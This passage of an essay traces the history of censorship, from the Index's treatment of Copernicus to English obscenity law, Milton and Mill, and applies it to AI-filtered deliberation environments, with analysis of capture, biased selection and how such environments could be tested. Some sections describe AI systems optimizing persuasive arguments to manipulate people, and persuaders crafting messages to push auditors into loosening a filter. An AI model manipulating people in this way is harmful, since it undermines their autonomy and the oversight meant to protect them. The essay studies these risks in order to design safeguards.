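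The *1616 Decree of the Holy Congregation for the Index against Copernicanism* called the doctrine that the earth moves false and "altogether contrary to the Holy Scripture", but did not call it heretical. It suspended Copernicus's book "until corrected", along with a commentary on Job by Diego de Zúñiga. It completely banned a letter by Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had argued that the doctrine was compatible with Scripture, and prohibited all other books that taught it. The work written to win over believers thus received the harshest treatment. Paolo Sarpi, a legal adviser to Venice, warned the doge that the decree would puzzle people. He objected to the "novel practice" of suspending an old book that the whole world had already seen (Vatican Observatory, 2016).

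The corrections took four years. The Vatican Observatory reprints the text of 15 May 1620, which contains eleven changes. The cardinals objected that Copernicus had presented the earth's motion as fact rather than hypothesis, but they wanted to keep the book because it contained so much useful material. They retitled one chapter "On the Hypothesis of the Triple Motion of the Earth", deleted a sentence that credited the arrangement to the Almighty, and removed a phrase that counted the earth among the stars. *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (Gingerich, 1981) describes an internal report that gives the reasons. The Church needed astronomy for its calendar, and removing the earth's motion would have destroyed the system, so the censors turned assertions into suppositions.

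Astronomers could still use a moving earth in their calculations as long as they did not assert that it moved. An administrator might be tempted by the same compromise and let the schoolteacher read an argument that insects matter morally, labeled as a philosophical exercise. She would learn how the argument goes, but the administrator would already have told her what to conclude.

Gingerich examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy of Copernicus's book to see whether owners had made the corrections the Church ordered. Of about 400 copies in Europe, 33 carried them. He estimates that censors altered about 60% of the copies then in Italy, few elsewhere, and none in Spain or Portugal. The deletions in Galileo's own copy hid almost nothing. Gingerich thinks the decree mostly gave Copernicus free publicity, and that Galileo's trial in 1633 did far more damage to science. The book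 stayed on the Index until 1835, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun.

### Measuring the damage

A single famous book is a poor guide to what happened to the rest. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, matched 2,118 authors on sixteenth-century indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe before 1651. They then compared how often printers in each city published listed and unlisted authors, decade by decade:

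Effect = (listed authors, after − before) − (unlisted authors, after − before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as a general slump in printing. Before the University of Paris issued its own index in 1544, an author it would list had a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city within 500 kilometres of Paris in a given decade. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, about two-thirds. For the Roman Index of 1559, the estimated drop is only marginally significant, and the number of editions did not clearly fall. In Spain there was little left to suppress, since the Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers for decades. Becker and his co-authors also cite an estimate that more than half of the roughly 1,000 writings condemned in 1559 contained nothing against religion.

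These figures cover books that had already been written. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to estimate how much censorship reduced the writing of new books. They collected records on 2,944 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. The median scholar's output, counting every edition, fell from 93 publications in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while output in most of northern Europe rose.

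Some of that fall has other causes, so the two economists built a model in which each generation learns from the best books it inherits. Printers choose between safe and unorthodox work according to its quality. Removing some unorthodox books makes the next generation's unorthodox work worse, so more printers choose safe subjects, and the process repeats with each generation. In the simulation, suppressing 18% of unorthodox books cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% over two centuries. Without censorship, the average logarithm of a scholar's publications would have been 43% higher (which is not the same as 43% more publications). Italy's falling incomes had about a quarter of that effect.

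Those results depend on the model, which assumes that knowledge spreads in this way, and nobody can count unorthodox authors directly. But about half of the estimated loss comes from people moving to safer work, which a simple count of banned books would miss. Michelangelo Ricci, for instance, a capable Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics for Church law. A filter could cause the same kind of loss. If people hold back arguments they expect it to block, as the schoolteacher's friend did with insects, its error rate will look better because it will have fewer good arguments to block.

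### Books that "deprave and corrupt"

English courts censored in the name of protecting readers' morals. The leading case, *R v Hicklin* (1868), concerned a pamphlet that claimed to expose the indecent questions priests asked women in confession. Henry Scott, who sold it, wanted to attack the Catholic Church, not to excite anyone. The court held that his motive was irrelevant and that the test was whether the text tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and into whose hands it might fall.

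Under this test, a court could judge a book by the effect of isolated passages on the most impressionable person who might pick it up. Prosecutors had to show only that the book tended to corrupt, so they never had to produce a reader it had corrupted. They used the law against Émile Zola's English publisher and a bookseller who stocked Havelock Ellis's study of homosexuality. In 1928, a magistrate condemned Radclyffe Hall's *The Well of Loneliness*, a novel about a lesbian that contained no explicit sex. He refused to hear the dozens of writers and other experts who were ready to defend it.

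Parliament changed the procedure in 1959. It kept the words "deprave and corrupt" but told courts to consider the whole work and its likely readers. It also allowed a defence that publication served the public good, and let expert witnesses testify on that question. Penguin Books tested the new law in 1960 with a cheap, uncut edition of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prosecutor asked the jurors whether they would want "your wife or your servants" to read it. The defence called 35 witnesses, including a bishop, and the jury acquitted.

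The prosecutor's question shows whom he thought the law protected. He was content for the male jurors to judge the book, much as the Church had been content for Salviani to read Gessner. But the case shows that a protective rule can improve without agreement on what corrupts people. The 1959 reforms, all of which an administrator could adopt, gave a work's defenders a hearing, made the court consider probable readers instead of the weakest imaginable one, and left the decision to people who were not professional censors.

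### Milton and Mill

John Milton published *Areopagitica* in 1644 to oppose an order of Parliament that required books to be licensed before they were printed. He cited Galileo, whom he had visited in Italy, as a prisoner of the Inquisition. Milton argued that good and evil grow up mixed together, so people become virtuous by meeting temptation and choosing well. He could not praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue", and he thought that a person who believes something true only because his pastor says so is "a heretic in the truth". He also objected that licensing books would achieve nothing unless the state licensed songs, dances and conversation too, and that nobody with the judgment to be a good licenser would accept such a tedious job.

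Milton's best-known claim is that truth has never lost to falsehood "in a free and open encounter". He applied this inconsistently, excluding Catholicism from toleration and accepting that the authorities could destroy a harmful book after publication.

The second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives four reasons against silencing an opinion. The opinion may be true, and whoever suppresses it assumes he cannot be wrong. It may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Eventually they also forget what it means, and it stops affecting how they live.

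Milton was confident that truth always wins, but Mill called the idea that it always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. He thought truth's only real advantage was that later people might rediscover it. He also criticized the Church's reading licences, which let priests study heretical books in order to answer them. The Church thereby admitted that knowing the other side was valuable, but denied that knowledge to everyone else.

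### Mill's premises and an optimizing machine

Mill relied on discussion to correct mistakes, and several of his assumptions fail when one speaker is an AI searching for whatever persuades.

Mill thought a belief deserves confidence when anyone may attack it and nobody has succeeded. But if a system can test thousands of attacks and keep the ones that work, as with the persuader who tried 20 lines of argument, a successful attack is weak evidence that the belief was wrong. Mill admitted that debate often makes partisans more extreme, and expected it to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who hears both sides. But an AI can hold a different private conversation with every bystander, so perhaps no two of them will have heard the same exchange. He also wanted people to hear opinions from those who sincerely hold them, whereas the meat producers' system would argue for the charity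 if the charity were using it.

Mill thought the law could do little about unfair argument, including the suppression of facts, because people so often argue unfairly in good faith. That reason may not apply to AI systems. A system that looks at forty inspection reports and chooses one can keep a record of all forty and the rule it used to choose. A regulator or administrator could require that record without deciding who is right about farming.

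The best reply on Mill's side is that somebody has to decide which messages are manipulative, and that person is as fallible now as before AI. A ban on machine persuasion would also suppress any true and important arguments that a machine found. A worse problem is that AI makes censorship easier as well as persuasion. Much of what people now find tolerable about the Index's history is the result of poor enforcement. Rome depended on other people to correct copies of Copernicus's book, and most of them did not. Gingerich suggests that French Jesuits regarded the Index as the Dominicans' business, and even the editor of Spain's own index left the text of his copy unchanged. An AI filter could have corrected all 400 copies overnight, along with every letter that mentioned them.

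Mill's argument is a strong objection to any filter that judges content for a whole society. It counts much less against rules that do not depend on anyone's opinion of a message's conclusion, such as disclosure of how the message was selected, equal limits on every sender, or a guaranteed reply. Mill was also arguing against coercion, and a schoolteacher who decides to avoid private AI conversations for three months is using her liberty. But his third and fourth reasons still apply to her, because a view she shelters by choice can become a prejudice as easily as one the state shelters.

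### Students who did not look

The effects of censorship can also persist after people gain a way around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2018) ran an experiment with 1,476 university students in Beijing who had no tool for getting past China's internet controls. They gave 963 of them free access to one for 18 months and encouraged 650 of those to look at blocked news sites. The encouragement lasted four months, starting with newsletters about foreign media and continuing with four quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

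Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tool. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that fewer than 5% of those without incentives used it to read foreign news. Encouraged students went from almost no time on the *Times* site to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. The newly exposed students knew more about censored events, reported 21% less trust in the government, and were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. About 23% of them later paid to keep their access.

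Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what the blocked news was worth to them. Fear is a less likely explanation, since a few dollars would hardly have overcome it. Students in uncensored countries may ignore foreign news too, so the experiment does not show that censorship caused the low interest. The encouragement also steered students to one newspaper, so their new opinions partly reflect what its editors chose to cover.

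A ban that people notice can have the opposite effect. When some of the students realized in April 2016 that the authorities had blocked *The Economist*, they spent more time reading it. Kepler's correspondent in Venice told him that a place on the Index would make Italians read his astronomy more attentively. A new ban draws attention to what it forbids, but after enough years people may no longer know that the forbidden material exists.

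### What a voluntary, temporary environment changes

In these cases, censors extended rules meant for heresy to writing about fish, and rules meant for pornography to a restrained novel. Censors have a constant reason to widen their rules, because people may blame them for letting a harmful book through but seldom learn of a good one they stopped. The designers of a protected environment can resist this by writing down its limits before it opens, in terms that leave little to interpret. "No private conversations with AI about animals" is harder to stretch than "nothing that would corrupt the participants". If the limits also expire at the end of each term, the administrator must justify renewing them even if nobody has challenged them.

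Mistaken bans lasted because the people they harmed had no way to overturn them. Italian doctors could ask for an exemption, but the ban stayed in force for everyone else. In a temporary environment, the administrator can keep every withheld message and hand them all over at the end. A mistake would then deprive the schoolteacher for a year, whereas readers of Copernicus were deprived for more than two centuries. People outside would keep writing and arguing in the meantime, so she could rejoin the debate when she left. As with the Amish and their neighbours, this works only if some people stay outside.

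Giving participants the collection may not be enough, since the Beijing students mostly ignored what they were free to read. The administrator should set aside time for participants to read what they missed before they leave, and could pay them to do it. Someone other than the administrator should choose what they read first, or the administrator's choices would shape their reading in the last month as they did in the previous eleven.

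Consent is the clearest difference, but it has limits. The schoolteacher can agree to a rule about messages, but she can't agree to lose a particular argument without knowing what it is. Her wish to renew may also result from what she was not allowed to hear. A fixed end date protects her better than a promise to lift the restrictions once it is safe. The cardinals, for example, suspended books "until corrected", but according to Gingerich they published specific corrections for only one.

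## Who runs the environment

Written limits and a fixed end date restrain an administrator, but they leave many decisions open. Suppose the schoolteacher spends a year in a house with 29 other people who want to work out what humans owe to animals. The administrator of the house has six powers:

- Defining manipulation. The administrator might rule that slaughterhouse photographs are emotional pressure and that photographs of contented farmers are not.
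- Admitting messages. The administrator decides which letters and articles come in, and when.
- Choosing interlocutors. A vet who works for pig farms might get a place while a vet who quit the industry does not.
- Setting the agenda. A month spent on cage sizes leaves less time to ask whether anyone should keep pigs at all.
- Writing summaries. Few participants will reread 400 pages of discussion, so most will remember whatever the summary includes.
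- Declaring the process finished.

Even the power to stop the process can greatly affect its outcome. Suppose the house starts out evenly split on a proposal, and each month chance moves the balance one step toward either side. The side the administrator prefers has about a 39% chance of being ahead after twelve months, but about a 77% chance of being ahead at some point during the year. An administrator who can end the process in any month can therefore double that side's chance of being ahead when it ends, without changing anyone's mind.

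### How capture works

Capture means using these powers for the purposes of the administrator or an outside interest. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers now treat his article as its source.

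The mechanism depends on who organizes. ProMarket (2021) explains that a small group of producers can cooperate to lobby and fund campaigns, while consumers are numerous, scattered and poorly informed. In one of Stigler's examples, from the early 1930s, truck weight limits that looked like road safety rules protected railways from competition. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

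One critic in ProMarket says that Stigler overclaimed, especially in presenting capture as the general rule. But designers of a protected environment need only the narrower point that a group with a lot at stake will work harder to influence an administrator than 30 participants will to supervise one. Stigler also allowed for capture by any "group of like-minded people", which would include a moral movement.

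He predicted that established firms would above all seek to control who may enter their market. When he wrote, the American board that regulated airlines had not let a single new major carrier start up since the board's creation in 1938. In a protected environment, the administrator controls entry. The meat producers' association and the animal charity disagree about pigs, but both might lobby for a rule that admits only accredited organizations. Such a rule would shut out a small group that wants to talk about insects.

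Unlike the truckers, who could read the weight limits and see whom they favoured, participants in the house cannot see what the administrator withheld, so they don't know what to complain about. They may also be the administrator's strongest defenders, because what they did hear persuaded them.

### Fifty-five arguments against forty-five

A small bias in admission can have a large effect. Suppose outsiders send the house 100 arguments for ending pig farming and 100 against, and the administrator admits 55 of those for and 45 of those against. The schoolteacher starts out 50% confident that pig farming should end, trusts the selection, and treats all the arguments as equally strong and independent.

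Her belief is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability she gives the claim. At 50%, the log-odds are 0. If each argument moves them by 0.1, then one argument alone would take her from 50% to about 52.5%. After hearing all the admitted arguments, she is at

55 × 0.1 − 45 × 0.1 = 1

which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If she had heard all 200 arguments, or 50 from each side, she would still be at 50%.

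A 55 to 45 split requires only ten of the administrator's 200 decisions to differ from an even-handed selection, and each could have a respectable reason, such as length or repetition. The split itself is also weak evidence of bias, because an honest administrator who drew 100 of the 200 arguments at random would get one at least this uneven about one time in five. Bias is easier to detect across many questions. If the administrator favoured the same movement by 55 to 45 on ten questions in a row, chance would be a very poor explanation.

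Counting the arguments would not catch a more careful administrator. Suppose the administrator admits 50 from each side, so the published totals are equal, but picks the better ones in favour, which move her by 0.12 each, and ordinary ones against, which move her by 0.10 each. The sum is 6 − 5 = 1, so she again ends at 73%.

Real arguments overlap and listeners tire, so the actual shift would probably be smaller. A listener who knew the administrator's leaning could also discount what she heard. But the house exists partly so that participants can stop suspecting every message, and an administrator they trust can change their views more than an advertiser could.

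### Who could do the job

A state can pay for the environment, punish people who smuggle messages into it, and let participants take complaints to court. But it has strong reasons to care what its citizens conclude about taxes, war or its own authority. It can also compel people to attend, which no other candidate can easily do.

AI companies understand persuasive AI best because they build it and can test it. But the association and the charity may both be their customers, and a company would have a stake in any discussion of how much AI people should allow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that if OpenAI trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Running the house would put OpenAI in much the same position.

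Religious and civic bodies have long run retreats and study groups, and many people already trust them. Most have moral commitments. If they declare those commitments, participants can take them into account, which is harder with an administrator who claims to have none. Such a body can still go wrong while sincerely trying to protect people. The Israeli committee that certifies kosher phones, for example, drew complaints for blocking help lines for abuse victims.

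The participants have the best claim to run the environment themselves, since the conclusions are supposed to be theirs. But any participant who screens messages has to read them before deciding which to block, and so loses the protection. A majority could also vote to keep out arguments it finds unpleasant. And even when every member votes, one person can gain control by setting the agenda, as an Amish bishop does.

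An AI administrator could record every decision and apply the same rule to every message. But nobody can yet check how it would treat an unfamiliar moral argument, and any bias in the model would affect every environment that used it.

None of these candidates should have all six powers. Participants could set the agenda and vote on when to close the discussion, under a rule they adopt before it starts. Advocates on each side could choose their own speakers and write their own summaries. The administrator would then have a narrower job, such as enforcing equal limits on senders, and capturing any one person would be less useful.

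### Whoever writes an AI's instructions

This division of powers can fail if the participants all use one AI assistant. An assistant usually receives standing instructions before a conversation begins, and whoever writes them can choose its sources, restrict the subjects it discusses and influence its summaries.

OpenAI publishes its rules for how models should handle such instructions in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers (the customers who build applications on its models), then users' requests (OpenAI, 2025). An administrator who built the house's assistant would be a developer. If the administrator told the assistant to discuss only the approved reading list, and the schoolteacher asked about something else, the assistant should normally follow the administrator's instruction, which she might not know existed.

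OpenAI does say it will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It also promises people who use its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, insight into the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages, but does not require, developers and organizations that run ChatGPT for their members to do the same. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that an explicit instruction can override. An instruction to lie to the schoolteacher about pigs might well count as manipulation, but an instruction to avoid discussing insects probably would not.

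OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. It also says users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. Neither safeguard works inside the house if the administrator has blocked every other assistant.

These rules changed on October 29, 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized them around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model subject to those constraints. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. So the administrator can still limit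 what participants learn.

One addition would help in a protected environment. Under the new text, a model that predicts what someone would decide after more thought should help them reflect, and should not treat the prediction as a decision they have already made. An assistant that followed this rule would not tell the schoolteacher what she would conclude after idealized deliberation and then act on that conclusion.

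Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against those rules, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 84% on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Developers have since replaced those models, and OpenAI reports broad improvement in its own tests. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that published rules let users report discrepancies or switch models. Participants could do neither unless they also knew the administrator's instructions.

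Readers of Shlegeris's essay on enclaves disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that a community's leaders could use the order of authority to keep members from learning anything that conflicts with its ideology. Another expected nearly everyone to eventually come across an honest chatbot and be persuaded by it. The reply was that people could reasonably have their own AI watch any conversation with a stranger's AI, since an honest chatbot and a predatory one would look alike from inside the conversation.

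A simple precaution is to show participants the assistant's full instructions and have it tell them whenever an instruction keeps it from answering. They would then know that the assistant wasn't allowed to discuss insects, and could ask why.

### Locked in to elect a pope

For centuries, cardinals have elected popes in isolation, in a meeting called a conclave, from the Latin for "with a key". After cardinals at Viterbo had failed for many months to agree on a pope, local officials locked them in and reduced their food. The cardinals finally chose Gregory X in 1271, and he made confinement a rule.

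In May 2025, 133 cardinals met to choose a successor to Pope Francis. They gave up their phones, and the Vatican switched off the mobile signal in its territory. Cooks, drivers and cleaners swore an oath of secrecy and faced excommunication if they broke it. The cardinals could not read newspapers or follow broadcasts, and could contact outsiders only for urgent reasons. They elected Leo XIV on the second day.

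The conclave limits its administrators well. An earlier pope wrote the rules, and the cardinals cannot change them while there is no pope. Nine cardinals, chosen by lot, collect, count and check the ballots. Nobody can declare the process finished, because it ends only when a candidate gets two-thirds of the votes, which in 2025 meant 89.

Someone can capture a protected environment before its participants are isolated. Pope Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 electors in the 2025 conclave. The cardinals also spent two weeks in preparatory meetings, when they could still read the news and talk with anyone. Isolation then protected whatever opinions they had formed, including any they had taken from campaigners.

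An outside interest can also enter through a legitimate participant, which a phone jammer can't prevent. In the 1903 conclave, a cardinal from Kraków announced the Austrian emperor's veto of the leading candidate, Mariano Rampolla. The cardinals protested but elected someone else, Pius X, who then banned such vetoes.

Secrecy in the conclave frees cardinals from pressure by governments and by one another, but it also leaves outsiders no way to check what happened. The conclave has an easier task than the house because it has to choose one person from a small group, while the schoolteacher needs time to discover which questions she should ask.

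### Who briefs a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations. Its members usually go home between meetings, so it does little to shield them from outside influence. But organizers choose most of what members hear during the sessions, and those choices have repeatedly caused disputes.

The French government asked the 150 members of its Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. A governance committee oversaw the programme and the choice of experts. Its two chairs were Laurence Tubiana, who headed a foundation that funds climate work, and Thierry Pech, who headed a left-leaning think tank. Critics questioned whether people with such commitments should shape what the members learned. This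 problem is hard to avoid, because the commitments that made critics distrust the chairs were also the reason they knew the subject well.

In 2020, Climate Assembly UK asked its 108 members how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, a date already set in law. Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that had demanded a citizens' assembly, wanted net zero by 2025 and objected that the most important point, the date, had been settled beforehand. Its Scottish branch later left the group overseeing Scotland's climate assembly, objecting to how organizers were choosing experts and framing the evidence.

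In Ireland, complaints came from the other political side. Opponents of abortion thought the speakers at the 2016–17 assembly on the subject favoured changing the law. The assembly's members had some control, because they debated the draft ballot papers and got them changed before voting.

Campaigners have reason to attack a process that goes against them, so a complaint by the losing side does not establish bias. But in each dispute, outsiders could name the chairs, read the question and list the speakers. Critics of the house would need at least as much information. The disputes also suggest a way to test the house's agenda. Before each topic begins, people on every side could write down the question they would have asked instead, and participants could vote on whether to take it up.

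### What each safeguard misses

Random selection stops an administrator from filling the house with sympathizers, but it works only if someone runs the lottery honestly. In 2018, Ireland's assembly removed seven replacement members after discovering that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Even an honest lottery might produce a house without farmers, because some people decline invitations and few farmers can leave their animals for a year. Random selection also doesn't control what participants hear once they arrive.

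Rotating administrators gives outside interests less time to win over any one of them, but it doesn't stop those interests from winning over the staff who stay. A new administrator depends on clerks who know the files and on a filter whose settings carry over, and may spend the first month reading the previous administrator's summaries.

A public log of exclusions would expose some crude forms of favouritism. It could list the sender, subject and stated reason for each blocked message without printing the text, which might be manipulative. It could also include a digital fingerprint of the text, so that a sender with a copy could check whether the message was logged and unaltered. But the log would not reveal the bias of an administrator who admitted 50 strong arguments from one side and 50 ordinary ones from the other. It would also omit questions that never reached the agenda and arguments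 that people decided not to send.

Outside auditors who read the blocked messages can judge their quality, so they might notice if the administrator kept out the best arguments against ending pig farming. But they will miss a bias they share with the administrator. For example, if they all went to the same universities and find religious arguments embarrassing, they may agree that excluding those arguments was sensible.

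Running several competing environments would let people compare their conclusions. If three environments studied the same question and one reached a very different answer, that would be a reason to examine what its participants had heard. This check fails if someone gains control of something the environments share, such as a funder or the AI model that screens their messages. Competition could also encourage administrators to confirm participants' views, because they need participants and people who want reassurance would choose the environment most likely to provide it.

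A right to leave limits how badly an administrator can treat people, but the participants who have been misled most successfully are content and have no reason to leave. Departures can also increase a bias. If 60 people favour a proposal, 40 oppose it, and 20 of the opponents leave in frustration, support rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. The administrator should therefore publish how many people left and let them explain why, and the final report should include their views.

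A fixed end date prevents the administrator from stopping when the favoured side is ahead and an emergency from becoming permanent. The administrator can still bias everything before that date, and can also schedule the favoured side's best speakers for the last week so that their influence is fresh at the end.

These safeguards work better together because they fail in different ways. Auditors can catch selection by quality, which a log misses, and a log lets senders catch auditors who overlook their complaints. Even together, they do little when the administrator and participants share a blind spot from the start.

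### Protecting the auditors

Auditors would face more manipulation than anyone else. In the earlier filter example, a third of the 270 blocked messages that auditors would have to read were manipulative, compared with 1.4% of the messages that participants read.

The administrator could divide the work among nine auditors. Each would read 30 of the 270 blocked messages, about ten of them manipulative, along with any available information about how the sender selected each message. The auditors should have no vote in the house and no contact with the participants, so that an auditor who changes their mind about pigs cannot pass the argument on. Their reports could be very short, perhaps just each message's number and whether the administrator was right to block it.

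An attacker can exploit even a short report. A persuader who cannot reach the participants might write messages that the filter is sure to block, to convince auditors that the filter is unjust and should be loosened. Dai's worry about guardians also applies here, because an honest proposal to improve a defence can look the same as an attempt to weaken it.

Two panels that have never met could review the same messages a month apart, and the administrator could change the filter only if both recommended it. That would guard against a bribed panel or a single persuasive auditor. It would not help much against a message that fools almost everyone, because the second panel would probably make the same mistake.

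## Testing whether the conclusions belong to the participants

Suppose the administrator is honest, the auditors find nothing wrong, and at the end of the year the schoolteacher and most of her housemates want pig farming to stop. They may have reached that view because of what they value, or because of hundreds of small choices the administrator made about speakers, topics and summaries. To find out, we have to ask whether the same people would have reached a different view in an equally good environment built by someone else.

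The words "equally good" matter because a different conclusion from a house that fed people false statements would be no reason to doubt this one. Outside judges could set standards for accuracy, time and access to opposing speakers, and decide whether each house meets them before anyone knows its conclusion. Judges who decided afterward could dismiss any unwelcome conclusion by finding fault with the house that produced it.

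Nobody can live the same year twice, so researchers would have to compare groups. They could use four tests:

- The designer test assigns people at random to environments built by different designers, and checks whether the verdicts differ by more than chance.
- The irrelevant-feature test changes something that should not matter, such as the order of topics or the choice of moderator, and checks whether the verdict changes too.
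- The values test compares participants who arrived with different values. Where a question depends on those values, they should still reach different conclusions.
- The endorsement test asks participants whether they still accept their conclusions after the protection ends.

### Eight houses and one proposal

Suppose eight designers each build a house, and organizers randomly assign 100 people to each. A year later, everyone privately rates a proposal to end pig farming from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Scores within each house have a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of people are within 20 points of their house's average. The eight house averages have a standard deviation of 6.

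The averages would differ a little even if the houses were identical, because some houses would happen to get more people who sympathize with pigs. We can separate this chance variation from the effect of design using variance, the square of the standard deviation. Chance alone should give the averages a variance of 20² / 100 = 4. Their actual variance is 6² = 36, so the remaining 32 is due to design.

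| | Among individuals | Among house verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from design | 32 | 32 |
| Variance from differences between people | 400 | 4 |
| Total | 432 | 36 |
| Design's share | 7% | 89% |

Design therefore accounts for little of the variation in individuals' views but nearly all of the variation in the houses' decisions. Averaging a house's 100 scores cancels most of the differences between people, but not the effect of the design, which everyone in the house shares. If the eight averages centre on 52, and a house recommends the ban whenever its average is above 50, about three of the eight houses will reject it.

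Recruiting more people for a single house would not solve this. If one designer had taken all 800 participants, the verdict would still vary between designers with a standard deviation of about 5.7. Averaging the verdicts of the eight houses reduces that to about 2.1. Anyone who wants a reliable verdict should therefore spend money on more designers before more participants.

Eight houses give only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation due to design could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 points. The calculation also assumes that people make up their minds separately, but housemates argue with one another for a year, and one persuasive person might convince a whole house. Each designer should therefore run at least two houses. If two houses by the same designer differ as much as houses by different designers, the differences are more likely due to who happened to live together than to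 the design.

Designers should also write down beforehand which verdict they hope for. If the four who favour a ban get averages of about 58, and the four who oppose one get about 48, that would be strong evidence that designers were steering people, perhaps without meaning to. The same spread would be less alarming if it were unrelated to the designers' hopes, though participants would still have reason to doubt a verdict that depended on which house they entered.

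If all eight houses agree, the designers may share a bias. For example, if they all use the same AI model to summarize discussions and its summaries play down religious arguments, every house's average could shift by 10 points and the averages would still be as close together as before. Organizers can reduce this risk by recruiting designers who disagree, such as a farmers' union, a religious order and an animal charity, and by having them use different AI models. But no designer is free of the assumptions of their time, so even eight houses run by rival citizens of ancient Athens would probably all have accepted slavery.

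### Groups that took the same question

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like this on moral questions. Some of the best evidence on how organized discussion affects opinions comes from Deliberative Polling, in which organizers survey a random sample of the public, provide balanced briefings, moderated small-group discussions and panels of opposing experts, and then survey the participants again in private.

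In September 2019, 526 registered voters came to Dallas for a long weekend of this kind, called America in One Room. Another 844 people answered essentially the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) examines the 26 proposals that most sharply divided the two parties. It reports that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of them, and that 19 of those changes were significant. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. The people who did not attend hardly changed their views.

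The weekend clearly changed participants' minds, but the comparison group attended no weekend, so we can't tell whether one designed by another team would have changed them in the same direction. That matters because, according to Fishkin and colleagues, people in earlier studies who received only the information changed their views little or not at all. If discussion causes most of the change, the designer's decisions about who talks with whom may matter more than the briefing papers.

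*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, reports an experiment in Colorado that supports this. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the views of people from the two cities moved further apart. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

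In Colorado Springs, conservatives who discussed climate change among themselves became more conservative on it. In Dallas, where Republicans and Democrats talked together, Republican opposition to the Paris climate agreement fell from 56% to 40%. The two studies differed in many other ways, including the year and the exact question. Even so, a designer who can choose between like-minded and mixed groups may be able to choose which way participants' views shift.

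Fishkin and colleagues think their design avoids what happened in Colorado because moderators raise arguments on both sides and nobody votes in public. Private voting alone is probably not enough to prevent it, because Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike.

The French and British climate assemblies had different targets to meet, so differences between their recommendations would prove little. An experiment with an AI mediator offers a closer comparison, because many small groups considered the same questions.

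### Forty groups and one machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and shows the group the top statements. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

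The researchers ran experiments with 5,734 people in total in Britain. In the experiment that compared the machine with human mediators, 439 participants took part and preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. In the main experiments, which had no human mediators, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. It didn't rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

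For a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, the researchers recruited 200 people representative of the British population, enough for about forty groups of five. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of those questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not move.

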